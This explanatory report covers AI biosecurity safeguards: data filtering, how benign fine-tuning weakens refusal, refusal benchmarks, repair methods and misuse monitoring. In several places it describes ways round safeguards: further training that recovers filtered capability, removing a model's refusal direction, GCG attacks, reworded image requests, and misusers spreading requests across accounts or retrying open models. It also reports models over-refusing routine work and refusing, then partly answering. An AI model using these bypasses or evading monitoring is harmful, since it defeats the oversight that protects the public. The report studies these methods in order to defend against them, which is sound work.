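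But Evo 2 supplied only part of that predictive power. Reading internal representations requires some labelled examples, which carry information of their own. As a control, Wei and colleagues ran the same test on a Llama language model that had not been trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2 did 52.8% better on mutations and 77% better on virulence, which implies correlations of about 0.10 and 0.26 for Llama, more than half of Evo 2's in each case.

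The recovered ability is also weak. In a summary for a general audience, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) calls it too modest and unreliable for easy misuse. The virulence data covered only influenza A, and the researchers tested only one filtered model.

Righetti and colleagues report that one of them, an AI engineer with no biology background, later repeated the further training with help from an AI coding agent. The model improved on the viruses it trained on, but its improvement on a small set of other viruses was not statistically significant. They consider the risk from Evo 2 itself low because other public models already perform better. But they worry that safeguards that rely on further training being difficult will weaken as coding agents improve.

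### Why filtered language models did better

The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted far more additional training than Evo 2 did. One likely reason is that many WMDP questions require precise facts, while a DNA model learns patterns, many of which related organisms share. Evo 2's recovery fits this explanation, since further training helped much more with close relatives of the new data than with distant ones. A filter for biological sequences may therefore have to remove far more than the dangerous items themselves, which would hinder legitimate research more.

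O'Brien and colleagues also had an unfiltered version of their model to compare against. Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered version of Evo 2, so they compared it with ESM 2, a protein model with a different design whose predictions about these mutations are only modestly accurate. Matching ESM 2 doesn't mean that Evo 2 recovered everything the filter had kept out.

The Evo 2 results show that a developer can truthfully report excluding certain data and still release a model with a good deal of the related capability, though neither study establishes how well filtering works for every kind of model. To support a claim about the finished model, the developer needs to report how it performs after further training and what knowledge can be extracted from its internal representations. Outsiders can check both for an open-weight model, as they did with Evo 2.

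### Knowledge that arrives through a search tool

A model that passes all four tests can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The "closed-book" version gave the model only the question, while the "open-book" version also included the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version because filtering had removed facts but not reading comprehension.

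O'Brien and colleagues found a partial remedy in circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on chosen subjects. Models trained this way resisted answering even when given the abstract. Filtering holds up better against further training, so the two methods complement each other. But when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the abstract, every defence they tested failed.

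A search tool may add little danger if it finds only pages that a person could find without the model. A model is more concerning if it can combine and explain material its user would struggle to understand, or if it can search a private collection.

The deployer has to deal with this gap, because it decides which tools to connect and which documents they can reach. The base-model trainer can add circuit breaking, but it doesn't know what a customer will put in its search index. The clinic could limit its chatbot's searches to drug regulators' websites and screen each page before the model reads it. It should then repeat the proxy questions on the complete chatbot with search switched on. A developer that offers a hosted model with built-in search is the deployer for this purpose.

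Keeping the knowledge outside the model can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only. The provider could then withdraw one user's access without changing the model.

### What outside evaluators can find out

Outsiders can run the stronger tests on a hosted model only if the developer lets them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter that normally screens requests switched off. Ordinary customers can't arrange this, and when the filter blocks a question, the tester can't learn whether the model can answer it.

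The arrangement worked well for tests of knowledge. SecureBio gave the more recent version 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. The model refused none and scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. This is much better evidence than a low score would have been, because a model can't easily score this high without expertise, while a model with that expertise could still score low by withholding correct answers.

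The results were less clear when SecureBio asked the model to carry out tasks with biological design software. The filter was off, but the model's safety training still led it to refuse most of these tasks, leaving too few complete attempts for firm conclusions. The model sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the solution anyway, so counting every refusal as ignorance would have underestimated what it knew.

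Leaving out the refused questions can inflate a model's score. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of one SecureBio test on human pathogens, yet did better than GPT-5.5 on the few questions it answered, which may have been easier. Charnock and colleagues list a more direct solution, which is to give evaluators a "helpful-only" version of the model that has not been trained to refuse. Evaluators would still need only black-box access, but the developer has to provide this version and trust them with it.

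Time is another limit. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had about a week, and so did outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

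Giving evaluators more access also carries risks for the developer. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a malicious evaluator could misuse a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting how long access lasts and recording what evaluators do.

Even with generous access, outside evaluators have to trust the developer about some facts. METR, another group that evaluates AI models, once had to take OpenAI's word that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Developers may also keep changing a model after outsiders have tested it, and customers who see only the hosted service can't check how closely the released model matches the version the evaluators saw.

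## Checking that a model still refuses harmful requests

A model that has dangerous knowledge can still refuse to share it. The base-model trainer usually teaches this behaviour after pretraining. The trainer collects harmful requests, has people or another model compare possible answers, and trains the model to give the preferred answers, which in this case are refusals. The trainer then tests the finished model on a set of harmful requests and reports how many it refused.

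That result doesn't apply to the software company's fine-tuned model, which may refuse much less often even if the company's data contains nothing harmful. Refusal can weaken after fine-tuning on 1,600 ordinary examples, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million tokens of deliberate retraining.

### How harmless data weakens refusal

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, how to rob a bank, and it refused. They then fine-tuned two copies of the model, each on 1,600 examples from a dataset that contained nothing endorsing robbery. The copy trained on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, answered the same request with a plan for the robbery. The copy trained on school mathematics problems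 still refused.

Earlier research suggests that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins, which may be part of the explanation. A model that opens with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse. Fine-tuning on examples that all start by helping can change those opening words, even if the trainer wouldn't recognise any of the examples as safety data.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how a model's weights change during fine-tuning. They trained one copy of a model to prefer safe answers and others to give harmful ones, then used the resulting weight changes to define a "safety direction" and two "danger directions" to compare with ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, another collection of instructions, the weights drifted steadily in the danger directions and hardly moved along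 the safety direction. The model's safety score fell from about 5 to below 1.

The score dropped only from 5 to 4 while the drift was fastest, and most of that fall came later, as the drift slowed. Cao and colleagues saw damage much sooner. In a typical run that weakened refusal, compliance had risen 9 points after 25 of the 200 training steps, out of an eventual 22. Because most of the damage can come late, a good result partway through training can't replace a test of the final weights.

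Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether fine-tuning weakens safety because of the data or because of the training itself. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones written by a small Llama model. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers left it far less harmful than fine-tuning it on the original ones. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from what is new in the data, which is hard to avoid because the purpose of fine-tuning is to teach the model something new.

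### Results for 138 fine-tuned models

The study by Cao and colleagues, published in November 2026, shows how common the problem is. They fine-tuned eight chat models, ranging from 8 to 32 billion parameters, on up to five harmless datasets. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events such as the order of the examples. Two other language models judged the answers to 288 harmful requests.

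Of the 138 fine-tuned models, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the model they came from. The type of fine-tuning data mattered a great deal. The table covers the 105 models that the researchers made by applying low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on, to seven of the chat models.

| Training data | Content | Runs that weakened refusal |
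|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Everyday instructions | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | Everyday instructions | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

The median rise in compliance was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, raised compliance more than low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only an add-on. The Llama model complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 34% to 59% after low-rank fine-tuning on the three instruction datasets, and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning on them.

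The overall share, 61%, depends on the mix of datasets the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of how many commercial fine-tunes lose their refusals. The reassuring MedQA result may not apply to the clinic, because exam questions have short, fixed answers, and conversations between nurses and patients probably resemble the instruction datasets more closely.

The dataset also doesn't reliably predict whether fine-tuning will weaken refusal. Mathematics training weakened it in three runs, all on OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 points. A fine-tuner therefore has to test the resulting model even when the training data seems safe.

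### A check on the model's internal states

A model might comply with harmful requests more often because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them but refuses less. The refusal rate doesn't show which. To find out, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate harmful from harmless requests using each original model's internal numbers. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned copies.

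At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. Slightly later, at the last formatting marker before the answer, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. The fine-tuned models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but the signal was weaker just before the answer.

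A company that fine-tunes models for customers could build a cheap check on this result:

1. Train a probe on the original model, using a few hundred harmful and a few hundred harmless requests.
2. After each customer's job, run a separate set of requests through the new model and take the reading just before the answer. The model doesn't have to write any answers, and nobody has to judge them.
3. Compare the separation with that of the original model and of earlier fine-tunes of the same model.
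4. Run a full refusal test, or repeat some safety training, when the separation has shrunk unusually far.

Within each family of fine-tunes, this reading ranked the models well by how much refusal they had lost, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.93. It doesn't give a compliance rate, and the service would have to calibrate it for every base model. Some Gemma models that had mostly kept their refusals retained only 42% to 50% of the original separation, while Qwen3-32B models that had lost some refusal retained 57% to 76%.

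The service could also use the probe at the end of each request as a live alarm, since fine-tuning barely affects that reading. But part of the probe's near-perfect score came from the test itself, which drew harmful and harmless requests from different collections. At its original threshold, the probe flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new collections, even in models without fine-tuning. An alarm would need broader training data and a new threshold.

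Both checks require access to the model's internal numbers, which the software company has if it holds the weights. If it fine-tunes a hosted model through a developer's or cloud platform's service, only the service can run the probe, so the company has to test the model's answers instead.

### Identical runs with different results

Fraser and colleagues studied how reliable a single test of a model's answers is. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on Dolly and Alpaca, five times for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the random seed. They tested the fine-tuned models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. Compliance rose substantially in every case, but the amount varied. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

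Cao and colleagues found the same problem in larger models. Compliance typically differed by 5 points among the three runs of the same recipe, and in one case by 26. For 4 of their 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs crossed the 10-point threshold and others didn't. Even if the software company retrains its model on exactly the same data, it has to test the new weights.

Even one set of weights can give different answers to the same request, because chatbots normally choose each word partly at random. When asked to insult Asian students, one of Fraser and colleagues' models produced a rebuke on one attempt and the insults on another.

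Compliance rates also count all compliant answers equally, however harmful they are. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of answers to hate-speech requests from 0 to 1. One Mistral model averaged about 0.3, but some of its answers scored around 0.9. When asked for political insults to use at a family dinner, the Llama model produced a harmless remark about the economy and the Mistral model produced a list of slurs, yet both answers counted as compliance. A low average can hide a few very harmful answers, so someone has to read the worst ones.

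### How to re-test after fine-tuning

These results suggest a procedure that the fine-tuner can follow before it hands over a model:

1. Collect harmful requests of a general kind, harmful requests from the product's own field, and harmless requests that look risky.
2. Send the same prompts to the original and the fine-tuned model, with the same settings.
3. Ask each prompt several times, using the settings that customers will get and any that they can change.
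4. Sort the answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and nonsense, and have a person check a sample and read the worst cases.
5. Compare the two models on harmful compliance and on refusals of harmless requests, and report the uncertainty in both.

Requests from the product's own field can reveal failures that a general test misses. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned for medicine. It complied with none of 100 general harmful requests but with 28.8% of harmful medical ones, so a clinic that saw only the general results would have thought the model safe. They don't report the original model's score on the medical requests, so fine-tuning may not have caused all of these failures.

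The number of prompts determines how small a change the test can detect. Suppose the original model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned model with 15%. If each model gets n different prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / n].

With 200 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is about 3.0 percentage points, so the 10-point rise from 5% to 15% is 3.4 standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. With 50 prompts per model, the standard error is 5.9 points and the same rise is only 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15% requires about 140 prompts per model, and a rise from 5% to 10% requires about 430. Comparing the models prompt by prompt usually makes the test somewhat more sensitive.

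Asking 50 prompts four times each is not equivalent to asking 200 prompts, because a model tends to treat the same request in the same way. Repetition is useful for a different reason, which is that it finds rare failures. If a model complies with a certain request one time in ten, a single attempt will miss the failure 90% of the time, while ten attempts will catch it with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

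The check includes harmless prompts because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. The clinic's chatbot, for instance, has to answer questions about overdoses because a worried parent may ask.

Testing a hosted model can draw a warning from its provider. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI warned them that their account had generated text for political campaigning, which its terms forbid. The researchers dropped the ten questions that had probably triggered the warning. A customer planning such a test should ask the provider first.

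### What 52 models refuse

Models vary widely in what they refuse, even before anyone fine-tunes them. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 models from ten developers on biology requests. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio, had experts write 398 requests that a model should refuse when they come from ordinary users and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. They asked each question ten times, and three language models judged the answers by majority vote.

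Models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of dangerous requests. The highest rate among open-weight models was 47.1%, for OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B. Some of the gap between open-weight and hosted models may come from filters around the hosted ones, because the researchers counted requests blocked by a filter as refusals. A developer can't attach such a filter to weights that people download.

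A developer's name is a poor guide to how often any one of its models refuses harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same developer as Sonnet 4.6, refused 41.1%. A deployer that switches to a cheaper model from the same developer could lose more than half of the refusals it was relying on.

High refusal also blocked some harmless questions, though the effect was limited. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The harmless questions it refused were mostly on subjects close to dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety, rather than on biology in general.

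Deployers also can't tell from an average score whether a model's weak spot lies in their own field. One theme, which the researchers keep secret for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous requests that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every request on that theme.

BioTIER measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct or useful. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous requests, but some of those answers may be wrong. Each question is a single message in English, and the researchers have not yet tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A determined user could therefore probably get a model to answer more often than its score suggests. In a summary for general readers, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that strong safeguards on hosted models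 offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

Developers have started to report their own scores on the benchmark, and these scores need careful interpretation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a refusal rate of 64.6%, second among the 13 models its developers evaluated, but at least 15 models in SecureBio's larger comparison scored higher.

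### Hosted models that change without notice

Marshall and colleagues tested four leading hosted models in May 2026 and repeated the test on 2 July with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous requests refused in May | Dangerous requests refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

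Three of the four models changed by at least 12 points within weeks, under the same names. Gemini's improvement coincided with a change in the service around the model. In May none of its refusals came from a filter on Google's service, and in July almost all did. None of the four models' scores on harmless questions moved by more than about 2 points, so the new filter made Gemini safer without making it noticeably less useful for biology.

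An old test result may no longer hold, so a customer of a hosted model has to repeat the test on a schedule. A contract could also require the supplier to announce filter changes.

### What the deployer adds or breaks

The deployer can change how often a model refuses without retraining it. Neumann and Singh point out that the developer, the deployer and the user each add instructions and settings, and that instructions with more authority can override others. An instruction from the clinic to answer every question about doses directly could conflict with the model's training to refuse some of them. Neumann and Singh describe such interactions but don't measure them, so the clinic has to test its own wording.

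A chat model is designed to receive the user's message inside special markers, which its safety training also used. When Chhabra and colleagues attacked the medical Llama 2 model by manipulating its word selection, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time with the markers and 18.4% of the time without them. A deployer that runs its own copy of a model could leave out the markers by mistake.

Randomness settings have a less consistent effect. The Llama models that Fraser and colleagues tested complied with more harmful requests on average when their output was more random, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference.

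Compression stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model can run on cheaper computers. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which compressing a model to 2 bits per weight left it more vulnerable than compressing it to 4 or 8. This is weak evidence about the milder compression that companies are more likely to use. But any compression changes the model's weights, so the deployer should test the compressed model instead of the original.

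Tools and outside filters can make a system refuse too much as well as too little. BioSecBench-Refusal (Wintermute, 2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on routine biology tasks and on tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. The refusals came most often from providers' filters, which acted before the agent began to reason about the task.

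A deployer can also add its own filter, a classifier that screens requests and answers. This can compensate for weak refusal, but only in that product. Testing with the filter on measures what users will experience, and repeating the test with it off shows how much the product depends on the filter. A customer of a hosted model can switch off its own filter but usually not the supplier's.

### Grok's image editor

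The product around a model affects the harm it can do. For example, Elon Musk's social network, X, built the image editor of Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, into its own site. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a stranger could then take an ordinary photo from someone's post, turn it into a sexualised image and circulate it on the same network. A refusal test that used only written questions would have missed this misuse.

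In January 2026, xAI announced technical restrictions on image generation. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that an investigation by the magazine Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok.com, a separate website. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) also reported that the explicit material was still there.

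Images that remain online could date from before the restrictions, so they are weak evidence of what Grok would still produce. Hutchinson (2026) reported more direct evidence a few days later in *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*, citing new research in which users could still generate such images.

By October Grok refused at least some of these requests. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a Guardian test that used a computer-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. Grok declined to remove a woman's dress, although it offered a "less explicit version" that might show underwear. It removed the hijab when asked. Google's Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab, then produced a picture with the woman's hair uncovered when the reporter asked for a more "western" look. A re-test should therefore include reworded requests, and the deployer has to decide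 which requests count as harmful for its own users.

These reports cover X, Grok.com and the chatbot at different times and with different requests, so they don't show that the same model allowed more in one product than in another. A fair comparison would require sending the same photos and requests to each product on the same day. Even then, a difference could come from a filter or from another version of the model.

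Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok on 23 November 2026. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful. The courts have not decided either case. The EU acted more directly by banning "nudification" apps, and the ban began to apply in December.

### Restoring refusal after fine-tuning

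The usual way to restore refusals is another round of safety training, but that takes computing power and examples of good and bad answers in the product's field, which a small company may not have. Chhabra and colleagues propose a method called SPECTRA that edits the weights directly. It relies on earlier research that found refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's internal numbers. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average of those numbers on harmless requests from their average on harmful ones.

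SPECTRA takes r from the original model and adds it to certain layers of the fine-tuned model, so that

new output of the layer = old output + β · r.

The value of β depends on how closely the layer's output resembles its usual output for harmful requests. It should be large for a harmful request and close to zero for a harmless one, so the edit should strengthen refusals without making the model refuse everything.

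The researchers tried this on five fine-tuned models. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the edit. GCG, an automated attack, searches for a string of text that makes a model comply.

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful requests in its own field | Requests with a GCG attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% |
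| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% |

The gains are uneven. The Llama finance model improved by two prompts out of 142 on finance requests, and the medical Llama model still complied with more than 10% of harmful medical requests. The edit also has to be tuned separately for each model.

SPECTRA raised the false refusal rate on 1,000 everyday instructions by 0.2 points on average and 1.3 at most. Five other repair methods raised it by averages of 7.5 to 94 points, so a tester should never judge a repair only by how the model responds to harmful requests. The instructions did not include risky-sounding medical questions, so the clinic would still have to check those.

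SPECTRA requires the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model. The software company has both if it started from an open-weight model, but a clinic that rents a hosted chatbot has neither and can only ask its supplier to make the repair.

### Preserving refusal during fine-tuning

A fine-tuner can also try to prevent the loss. In Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, the original weights stay fixed while small added modules learn to adjust the model's internal states. The training minimises

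task error + λ × (change along the refusal directions)²,

where λ sets how heavily the training penalises such changes. The modules remain free to change the model in other directions to learn the new task.

Asif and Amiri tested this by fine-tuning models on just ten harmful examples. After ordinary low-rank fine-tuning, a Llama model complied with 70.5% of the requests in a standard set of harmful prompts. With RefusalGuard, it complied with 0.85%. But accuracy on school mathematics was lower with RefusalGuard than with ordinary fine-tuning: 67% rather than 76% for the Llama model, and 60.4% rather than 70.5% for a Gemma model. A company that fine-tunes a model to improve it at a task may not accept a loss of nine or ten points. The ten harmful examples are a stress test, so these figures don't predict how RefusalGuard would affect refusals or accuracy with a clinic's ordinary data.

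Wang and colleagues offer a check on the data before training starts. They calculate how a single training step on each example would move the weights, then score the example by

risk = movement in the danger direction − movement in the safety direction.

A fine-tuner could inspect or drop the examples with the highest scores. An ordinary toxicity filter can't find them because their text is harmless. Calculating the scores requires the model's weights and extra training runs to establish the two directions. The dataset builder could calculate them for an open-weight model if it knew which model its customer would use. Wang and colleagues report that scores from one model carry over to others, which would make the method more practical for a builder selling to several customers.

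All of these methods work only if whoever holds the weights cooperates. Chhabra and colleagues note that deleting the refusal direction from a model's weights reliably bypasses its safeguards, so a person who downloads a repaired open-weight model can undo the repair. A company that fine-tunes hosted models for its customers has more control, because it can apply a safeguard to every job and decline to release a model that fails the re-test.

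## What each layer can see of misuse

A refusal test shows how a model answers harmful requests that a tester wrote, but not who will send such requests after release or what they will do with the answers. Misuse depends on the user's purpose and on what happens outside the conversation, so no test before release can determine whether people will misuse a product.

The same text can be misuse from one person and legitimate work from another. After an intrusion in July 2026, staff at the model repository Hugging Face submitted large volumes of the intruder's commands to leading hosted models to find out what the intruder had done. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the filters couldn't distinguish someone responding to an attack from the attacker. The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2,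 on their own computers.

Developers also can't anticipate everything that users will build around a model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which users can get more out of a model than its developer did in testing. They can spend more computing power on each answer, connect the model to tools and other software, or give it restricted data that the developer never had. One example is a group backed by the Chinese state, which in autumn 2025 built a complex attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Goemans and colleagues want developers to test before release, because the base model limits what anyone can build on it, and they also want monitoring afterwards.

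### The monitoring steps

Monitoring a running service takes five steps:

1. A classifier scores each request, and often the answer too, for signs of misuse.
2. The service keeps a record of the request, the answer, the time and the account.
3. Software links these records across time, to find users who spread a project over many conversations, and across accounts, to find groups that act together.
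4. A person reviews the most suspicious cases.
5. The service suspends the accounts involved and reports serious cases to other companies or, where incident-reporting law requires it, to the authorities.

Linking works only on records the service still has. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service. All four can identify the customer behind a request and trace the request later. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days, though some models, including Claude Fable 5, have their own rules. A user who asked for one piece of a harmful project every two months would never have two pieces in a 30-day log at once.

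A service can have these features and still fail to stop a determined person. Ansari rated account identification and request tracing against 12 kinds of adversary (four roles, each at three levels of ability) and judged them adequate against two, partly adequate against two, inadequate against two and irrelevant to the other six. Ansari based these judgements largely on published documents, not on the results of attacks on the services.

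### What each party sees

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own users, their messages and what the product is for | The same people's activity on other products |
| Cloud platform that hosts a model | Traffic from all the customers on that platform | Traffic elsewhere, and the people who use each customer's product |
| Cloud platform that only rents out computers | The customer's account, payments and use of computing power | The content of requests |
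| Developer of a hosted model | Patterns across all the accounts on its own service | Each user's purpose, and the people who use a customer's product |
| Developer of a downloaded model | Nothing | Any use of the model |
| Victim | The damage, and sometimes the attacker's actions | Which model the attacker used |

The deployer is best placed to judge whether a request fits the product's purpose. A request for a convincing email from a bank would stand out on a clinic's website but not in a general assistant. The deployer may also know who the user is. If the clinic rents a hosted model, the developer can trace a bad request to the clinic's account but normally needs the clinic to identify the patient who typed it.

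If the clinic's chatbot runs on downloaded weights, only the clinic sees the conversations. The model's developer receives no traffic, and the cloud platform knows little more than how much computing power the clinic uses. Nobody will carry out all five steps unless the clinic does it or pays someone else to.

### Why most alarms are false

Misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, which makes it hard to find even with a good classifier. Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests and 100 of them are misuse. Its classifier catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any service:

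true alarms = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Reviewing every alarm at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. If the service acted on every alarm without review, it would block about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about nine harmless requests in a million, less than a hundredth of the rate in the example. The service could instead raise the alarm threshold, but it already misses ten harmful requests and would then miss more.

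A small deployer has the opposite problem. If the clinic's chatbot gets 20,000 messages a month, the same classifier would produce about 20 false alarms, and a nurse could read them all. But at the same rate of misuse, the clinic would receive about one harmful request every five months, far too few to learn patterns of misuse.

### What account history and context add

A second piece of evidence can make an alarm much more informative. The effect of evidence is easiest to calculate with odds, which here means the number of harmful requests for each harmless one:

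odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of misuse flagged / share of harmless requests flagged)

In the example, the odds of misuse before the alarm are about 1 to 100,000. The alarm multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, raising them to 0.009. Suppose the account's use of computing power also jumps at the time of the request, and such jumps are 100 times as common with misuse as with ordinary use. If the two signs are independent, the odds rise to 0.9, a probability of about 47%.

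Goemans and colleagues propose such a combination for cloud platforms. A classifier's alarm and a jump in computing use could together justify checking the customer's logs, unless the platform has checked the user's identity and the activity fits that user's legitimate purpose. They are unsure whether misuse takes enough computing power to stand out.

An account's history can help even more. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts with 100 requests each, and five of these accounts sent all the harmful requests, 20 each. The service reviews only accounts with at least three alarms. A harmless account averages 0.1 alarms and has about a 0.00015 chance of reaching three, so roughly 15 harmless accounts will be reviewed. The five misusing accounts average 18 alarms each and will almost certainly be reviewed too. Reviewers then examine about 20 accounts instead of 10,000 alarms,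 and about a quarter of those accounts are real cases.

That calculation assumes that false alarms are spread randomly across users, but they are likely to cluster, because a virologist or a security tester may send worrying requests every day. Ranking users by their number of alarms would put these people at the top. To clear them, a reviewer would need to know their profession, which the deployer often knows but the developer may have to ask for.

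A misuser can also avoid detection by spreading requests across more accounts. If each of the same 100 harmful requests came from a different account, each account would have only about a 0.4% chance of reaching three alarms. The service would then probably find none of them unless it could link the accounts.

### Campaigns spread across thousands of accounts

Anthropic faced this problem in the distillation campaigns it reported in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax generated more than 13 million, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary business customer could easily reach.

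Single requests also looked ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Information about the accounts then linked them to particular companies. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Technical details of the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

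No deployer could have seen these patterns, because each sees only its own product. A cloud platform could have seen part of them, since some accounts reached Claude through other companies' platforms. Anthropic says industry partners had in some cases observed the same actors, and it now shares technical details with other developers, cloud providers and authorities.

Anthropic made the attribution itself, and the companies it accuses are its competitors. An outsider would need Anthropic's logs to check the accusation. The figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic found.

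Distillation is in one respect easy misuse to detect, because it requires a huge number of answers. Someone who wants help with one dangerous laboratory step may need only a few. Linking accounts does little to find such a person, so the service depends much more on its classifier and what it knows about the user.

### Open models and resold access

Developers of hosted models can't monitor people who use somebody else's model. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) of "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. The warning concerns attackers who use software designed for testing an organisation's own defences. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine this software with "cheap, capable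 open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which programs send requests to a hosted model.

When attackers run an open model on their own computers, no request reaches a developer or a cloud platform, so neither has anything to classify or record. Attackers can also keep trying until a safeguard fails, without leaving the record that repeated attempts would leave on a hosted service. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI, told a conference that the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, Loui said, the attacker can start a new session and ask again.

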